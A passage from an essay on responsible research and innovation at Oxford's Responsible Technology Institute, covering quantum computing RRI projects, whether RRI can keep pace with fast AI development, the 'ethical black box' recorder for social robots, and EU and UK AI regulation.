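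The team used a University of Oxford grant to find out whether quantum computing needed a national RRI hub. Ten Holter, Jirotka and Inglesant published their case through the RTI in 2021 as *Creating a Responsible Quantum Future*. They had approached 40 people in universities, companies and policy, and interviewed the 20 who agreed. All 20 thought responsible approaches were important, and one said they would keep a dedicated RRI person "really busy". People in small companies said they had no such person because investors wanted returns and neither incentives nor rules gave RRI any priority.

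The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and that people who favoured RRI may have been more likely to take part. They were also asking whether the country needed more of a service they themselves provided. They recommended a dedicated hub with central government investment and were still arguing for one in 2024. The University of Oxford lists interview transcripts, papers, a roadmap and a video among the project's outputs, and says the project laid the groundwork for another with the professional services firm EY.

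Jirotka led that project, which began in January 2023 with funding from the successor hub and EY. It meant that RRI specialists were again working with Oxford's quantum computing hub. The project ended in June 2024 with a white paper, *Towards responsible quantum computing*, for which Ten Holter, Inglesant and colleagues surveyed 38 experts, half of them academics. Three of the four authors came from the RTI and the fourth, Mira Pijselman, from EY.

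Thirty-six of the 38 respondents agreed that it is important to consider how new technologies may affect society, but few people would reject that statement. The answers about eight future scenarios are more informative. Twenty-one respondents gave a high probability to a "quantum divide", in which only a few countries or regions have access to the technology. Only ten gave a high probability to quantum computers breaking encryption before defences are ready, though 27 thought the impact would be high. The recommendations were for realistic timescales, fairer access and less talk of a race. These are sensible priorities for policymakers, but a laboratory could not use them to decide which experiment to change.

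In the white paper, Ten Holter and colleagues concede that nobody can know what would have happened in other fields without RRI. They still draw a lesson from nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which have a longer history of RRI and have had fewer scandals than AI. The comparison is weak because far more people use AI, often in decisions about other people, so it has had many more chances to cause a scandal.

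Industry has since produced principles of its own through the Responsible Quantum Industry Forum. The government-funded National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) leads the forum, with the industry bodies UKQuantum and techUK as co-chairs. According to techUK's *Launching the Responsible Quantum Industry Forum's principles*, the forum has more than 40 members and seven principles:

- open collaboration
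- being forward-looking and responsive
- transparency and explainability
- safety and reliability
- privacy and security
- equitability, fairness and inclusivity
- accountability

The second principle asks members to consider the effects of their technology in advance and respond proportionately, which is close to "anticipate" and "act". The principles came from a draft by the forum's core team, a one-day workshop and an online consultation. techUK thanks 32 contributors, including Pijselman and Piers Clinton-Tarestad, an EY partner who co-signed the white paper's foreword. None of the 32 is from the RTI. Oxford may have had some influence through EY or the NQCC, but the institute can't claim the principles as its own work. The principles also don't include any way to check whether a company follows them.

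The RTI has a more direct role in the current round of hubs, which the government funded in 2024. Ten Holter works on QCi3, the Oxford-led quantum computing hub, which involves more than 50 investigators at 18 universities. The QCi3 Hub's *Responsible Quantum Innovation Workshops @ Edinburgh Quantum Fringe* describes a morning of workshops on ethics, society and policy that Oxford's RRI team led in Edinburgh in June 2025. Ten Holter also worked with the previous hub on a new public dialogue about quantum computing, according to the Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub's *The Quantum Collective*.

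Ten Holter has also helped to organise workshops at Quantum Week, an annual conference run by the engineering association IEEE. The 2024 workshop aimed to move beyond definitions and discuss how to put responsible quantum computing into practice. *Responsible quantum*, by Ten Holter, Natasha Oughton and colleagues, reports that one speaker proposed adapting the "know your customer" checks that banks use, which would require suppliers to change what they do, to reduce the risk of harmful uses of quantum computers. For the 2026 conference in Toronto, Ten Holter was one of six co-organisers from five institutions and, with Oughton of the NQCC, a main contact. The call for papers, in the Responsible Technology Institute's *IEEE Quantum Week 2026 workshop on Responsible Quantum In Practice*, again asked for "concrete activities" that put the principles into practice, which suggests that the organisers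 still wanted more examples.

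## Whether responsible research and innovation can govern fast-moving AI

The NQIT team had five years to work on a technology that was a long way from use. AI companies release new models every few months, and the public can often use them the same day. Critics doubt that RRI can govern work like this, for three distinct reasons. Deliberation may be too slow. A public funder's conditions don't bind a company that pays for its own research. And a promise to "act" gives nobody the power to stop a project. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others, since a company could still ignore a faster review.

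### Speed

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would grow roughly tenfold during a one-year review. A panel that began when models could do two-hour tasks would report when they could do twenty-hour tasks, and its conclusions about which jobs or safeguards were at risk might already be wrong. Jirotka's group described the "rhythm of ICT" in 2017, but this pace is much faster than that of most software they had in mind.

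METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were less certain. It is less certain that the test tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A review of AI in a real workplace would probably go out of date more slowly than METR's estimate implies, but a year would still be a long time.

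*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a report from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, makes the objection at length. An OpenAI model drafted the report, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. It considers *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies and governments race one another. RRI assumes that people have time to think and are willing to share what they know, and neither would be true in that scenario. The report concludes that responsible innovation is not obsolete but is "insufficient alone". But some of its evidence concerns companies that could have made time and chose not to, rather than the speed of AI development. Some companies cut their ethics teams, and developers largely ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training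 large models.

Defenders of RRI can reply that it never depended on forecasting, and that some of the preparation it requires stays useful for longer than any estimate of what a model can do. A hospital that has worked out who is responsible for an AI system's wrong diagnosis, and how a patient can challenge it, can reuse much of that plan for the next model.

Another reply is that researchers can repeat the exercise. Janssen (2025), in *Responsible governance of generative AI*, argues that organisations should treat generative AI as part of a system in which people, data, policies and software keep changing one another, so governance has to change with them. RAILS, a project involving York, Leeds, University College London and Oxford, applied a similar idea to autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles. The Responsible Technology Institute says the project started from the fact that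 these systems often work in changing environments and may change themselves over time. Approval at release therefore can't settle whether a system will be safe or acceptable several years later.

Carolyn Ten Holter and Jirotka built repetition into the Beehive Framework, a procedure they published in 2024 after 61 interviews with people in industry, universities and policy. A team first consults outsiders about its plans and imagines what effects the plans might have. It then reflects on what it has heard, narrows the options and makes a decision. At each stage it records people's concerns in hexagonal cells on a shared online whiteboard, including those it can't yet address. The team then repeats the process, usually completing it two or three times in all.

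In one of their examples, members of the public expected self-driving vehicles to record data for accident investigators, but recording enough detail would produce terabytes of data on every journey and intrude on the privacy of passers-by. A team using the framework would document that conflict and return to it when the technology improved. A funder or another outsider could then use the completed Beehive to ask why the team had rejected a particular concern. Ten Holter and Jirotka report that people in small projects found it easy to use, but accept that it doesn't determine what a team should decide and will achieve little if incentives reward other priorities. Repeating the process also helps only when each round is short compared with the time between releases.

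The third reply is that society may change more slowly than the models do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, hospitals, schools and employers have more time for deliberation than METR's figures suggest.

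That is less reassuring about harms that can occur without any institution changing. Weerawardhana, Walker and Patel, in *Why Responsible Research and Innovation matters in AI research*, point out that people used the chatbot Grok to create demeaning images of others after its release. Anyone with an account could do that immediately. For such harms, the useful time for RRI is before release, when the company controls the model and the timetable.

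### Reach

EPSRC could hold back the SPICE balloon because it was paying for the test. It has no such power over a company that trains a model with its own money, and governments may not want such power. Philip Inglesant, who had worked on RRI in the quantum hub, warned in *Responsible AI* (2025) that the AI boom "threatens to run like a steamroller over responsible innovation". He was writing for the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, and he blamed competition between countries as well as companies. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended that the government "be on the side of innovators". In February 2025 the UK and the US declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that more than 60 countries had endorsed.

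A British funder also has little influence over who in other countries can build or check AI systems. *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024), a response to a United Nations advisory body, called for sustained investment in regions that lack data, computing power and trained people. Bernd Stahl's original work with Jirotka was about the questions a research team should ask itself, and no team can correct that kind of inequality through its own project.

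The best reply is that RRI can reach company researchers by other routes. Many of them want to publish, so a conference can set conditions that a research council can't. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), including Helena Webb of Oxford's Department of Computer Science, compared this rule with ethics boards and funders' requirements in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. They thought a successful requirement could bring benefits very like those of AREA, with researchers anticipating effects, reflecting on them and perhaps changing direction.

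Prunkl and colleagues were far from sure that the conference's impact statement requirement would succeed. Authors might treat the statement as a formality, and readers might feel falsely secure if it left out serious risks. The requirement also came late in the process, because researchers have usually finished a project by the time they submit a paper. Still, the conference referred 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues analysed the design of the requirement and did not test whether it changed later research. A company can also avoid the requirement by not publishing, which is easiest for the commercially sensitive work that outsiders would most like to see.

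The RTI has tried to involve the public more directly. With funding from the Minderoo Foundation, it planned a "community lab" on AI at the Upper Norwood Library Hub in south London. The institute said the lab would hold five sessions in 2023, each on one aspect of AI and led by experts from the institute and ORBIT's successor company. The lab was meant to develop ways for a community to make decisions about AI. That is more ambitious than a public talk, but the institute names no organisation that had agreed to follow the community's decisions. A library group might usefully advise its local council on buying an AI system, but it would have much more trouble influencing the company that made the system.

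### Whether RRI's categories still fit

A more basic problem, according to Bylieva and Nordmann's *Ontolytic Effects of AI* (2025), is that AI takes apart categories that people normally take for granted, including some that RRI relies on. They call this effect "ontolytic". The European version of RRI starts with a social problem and invites researchers to help solve it, whereas AI seems to advance by its own logic, with little regard for what society needs. They suggest in a footnote that this independence may be a myth, because demand for surveillance and automation also drives AI forward.

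Their point about authorship is harder to answer. Generative AI lets people issue text in their own name without producing it, so it is less clear who vouches for it. AI is also used in the process that is supposed to govern it. In the Arizona report, for example, a model built by one of the companies under discussion drafted a critique of responsible innovation. A research team could just as easily ask a chatbot to fill in all sixteen cells of the AREA-4P grid, and might well get sensible answers without reflecting on anything themselves.

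Bylieva and Nordmann also think that RRI is too closely tied to European values. Image generators distort the cultures they depict, and they think this is a feature of the technology, partly because of its grounding in English, rather than a bias that engineers can simply remove. They also regard the preference for a neutral procedure, which tolerates every idea of a good life, as a Western value. Their criticism therefore extends to AREA, even though it sets out a procedure and doesn't list values as the European Commission's version does. They propose widening RRI rather than abandoning it. For a team building a language model, that would at least mean giving people from the cultures the model portrays some say in how it portrays them.

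Defenders of RRI in AI research see its looseness as an advantage. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that ethics approval happens once, whereas researchers need to keep thinking about the effects of AI throughout a project. They say that RRI deliberately has no definitive guide, because a fixed procedure would soon become a "tick box" exercise. They recommend AREA-4P and a deck of prompt cards based on it. Open questions are probably better suited to a changing technology than a fixed list of risks is. But Weerawardhana and colleagues also say that doing RRI well takes commitment, time and the right people, which prompt cards can't supply.

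### The ethical black box

The RTI's most concrete work on AI deals with what happens after something goes wrong. It began in 2017, before the RTI existed, when Jirotka and Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They developed the idea together in RoboTIPS, a five-year project that EPSRC funded through a fellowship for Jirotka.

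The project concentrates on social robots, which interact directly with people. Industrial robots usually work inside safety cages, but toys and care robots can't, so accidents are more likely. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robot Accident Investigation* that social robotics without accident investigation would be as irresponsible as aviation without it.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the recorder. The recorder stores the robot's sensor data, its motor commands, what the motors actually do, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Each record includes the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones. The recorder also holds the name and contact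 details of a person responsible for the robot, which is a simple answer to one of the questions in AREA-4P.

The data are meant mainly for accident investigators. Designers and operators could also use them to find faults, and a robot might use them to answer a user who asks why it just did something. The draft leaves a large gap by making almost all the operational data optional, including the robot's decisions and its reasons for them. This is understandable, because robots have different sensors and some may not be able to give reasons, but a manufacturer could follow the standard and still record very little of use.

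The team tested the recorder in three mock investigations. RoboTIPS reports that in July 2022 five volunteers in Bristol acted out an accident involving Pepper, a humanoid robot playing a carer. Two investigators, an accident expert and a robot safety expert, inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the data and correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023 the RTI hosted a case about a girl whose strong attachment to a robot dog caused her distress. The scenario also included a software virus. The team staged only the investigation, partly for ethical reasons, and the investigators found out why the dog had started to misbehave.

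The third test, in February 2024, is the most informative because part of the recorder failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker who wears a powered suit to lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with a colleague, who falls. Later, working alone, he drops a box on his face and says that the suit stopped responding. The investigators quickly solved the second accident because all the readings had gone to zero at the same moment, which showed that the suit had lost power. They recommended a fail-safe to prevent the suit from locking if it lost power while the wearer was carrying a load.

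The investigators could not establish whether the suit's wearer had pushed his colleague. The data showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the wearer's muscle sensors. The recorder also took readings only once a second, so it might have missed a brief push. The investigators had little confidence in their conclusion about the first accident and suggested an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

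These tests show that investigators can use the data, and that witnesses alone may not be enough. They don't show how much the recorder adds, because no second group investigated the same case without it. The team had also planned the accidents, including the loss of power. A real inquiry would take weeks or months, and a manufacturer facing a lawsuit might cooperate less than a volunteer playing that role.

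The RoboTIPS *project information* page also presents the recorder as part of a process of reconciliation, meant to keep one accident from putting people off social robots altogether. Public trust may be a reasonable result of honest investigations, but investigators would need the freedom to conclude that people should not use a particular robot at all.

The recorder is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, because designers who can't foresee every harm can at least make sure they learn from the first few. A recorder for a large language model would be harder to build. A company can store what users type and what the model replies, but the reasons for a reply are harder to recover than a motor command, and the records could contain a lot of private conversation.

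### Force and the law

Nothing in AREA can make a team "act" on what it learns. Defenders of RRI have to reply that the authority to stop a project can come from outside, as it did for SPICE. A company's board could provide that authority by refusing to release a model until the team had met agreed conditions, and a legislature can provide it for everyone.

The European Union now has much stronger powers than any RRI scheme. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a company has had a public grant, so they address much of the problem of RRI's limited reach as well as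 its weak enforcement.

Laws don't solve the problem of speed. The Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after generative AI took off. Companies could release several generations of models before the Commission gained its powers over them. The law may also be weaker at the research stage. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' internal testing outside the Act. RRI is meant for that stage, but it depends on companies choosing to use it.

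Britain has no comparable act. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said the government would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, wants international principles first.

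The RTI has taken part in this debate. Jirotka and Keri Grieman, a RoboTIPS researcher, featured in the *New Statesman*'s June 2025 Spotlight, which the RTI lists under the question "Does the UK Need an AI Act?" The group's other work makes it fairly clear that its members see RRI as a complement to law. Winfield says in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that he and Jirotka want all robots, and some AI systems, to carry a black box "by law". The draft standard also states a hope that regulators will require one.

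Ten Holter and Jirotka took a similar view when they introduced the Beehive Framework. They thought machine learning would probably soon need formal regulation, including legislation, and saw RRI as a way to deal with problems before legislation exists and in more detail than it can easily cover. Inglesant counts the EU's AI Act among the challenges to governments and companies that want to abandon responsible AI, and says that the difficulty of regulating a new technology "must not be the excuse to do nothing".

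The black box shows how responsible innovation and regulation could work together. Researchers designed a recorder, tested it and found some of its faults, which gives a regulator a specific design to require and improve. Until a regulator requires one, each manufacturer can decide whether to fit a recorder and who may see the data.
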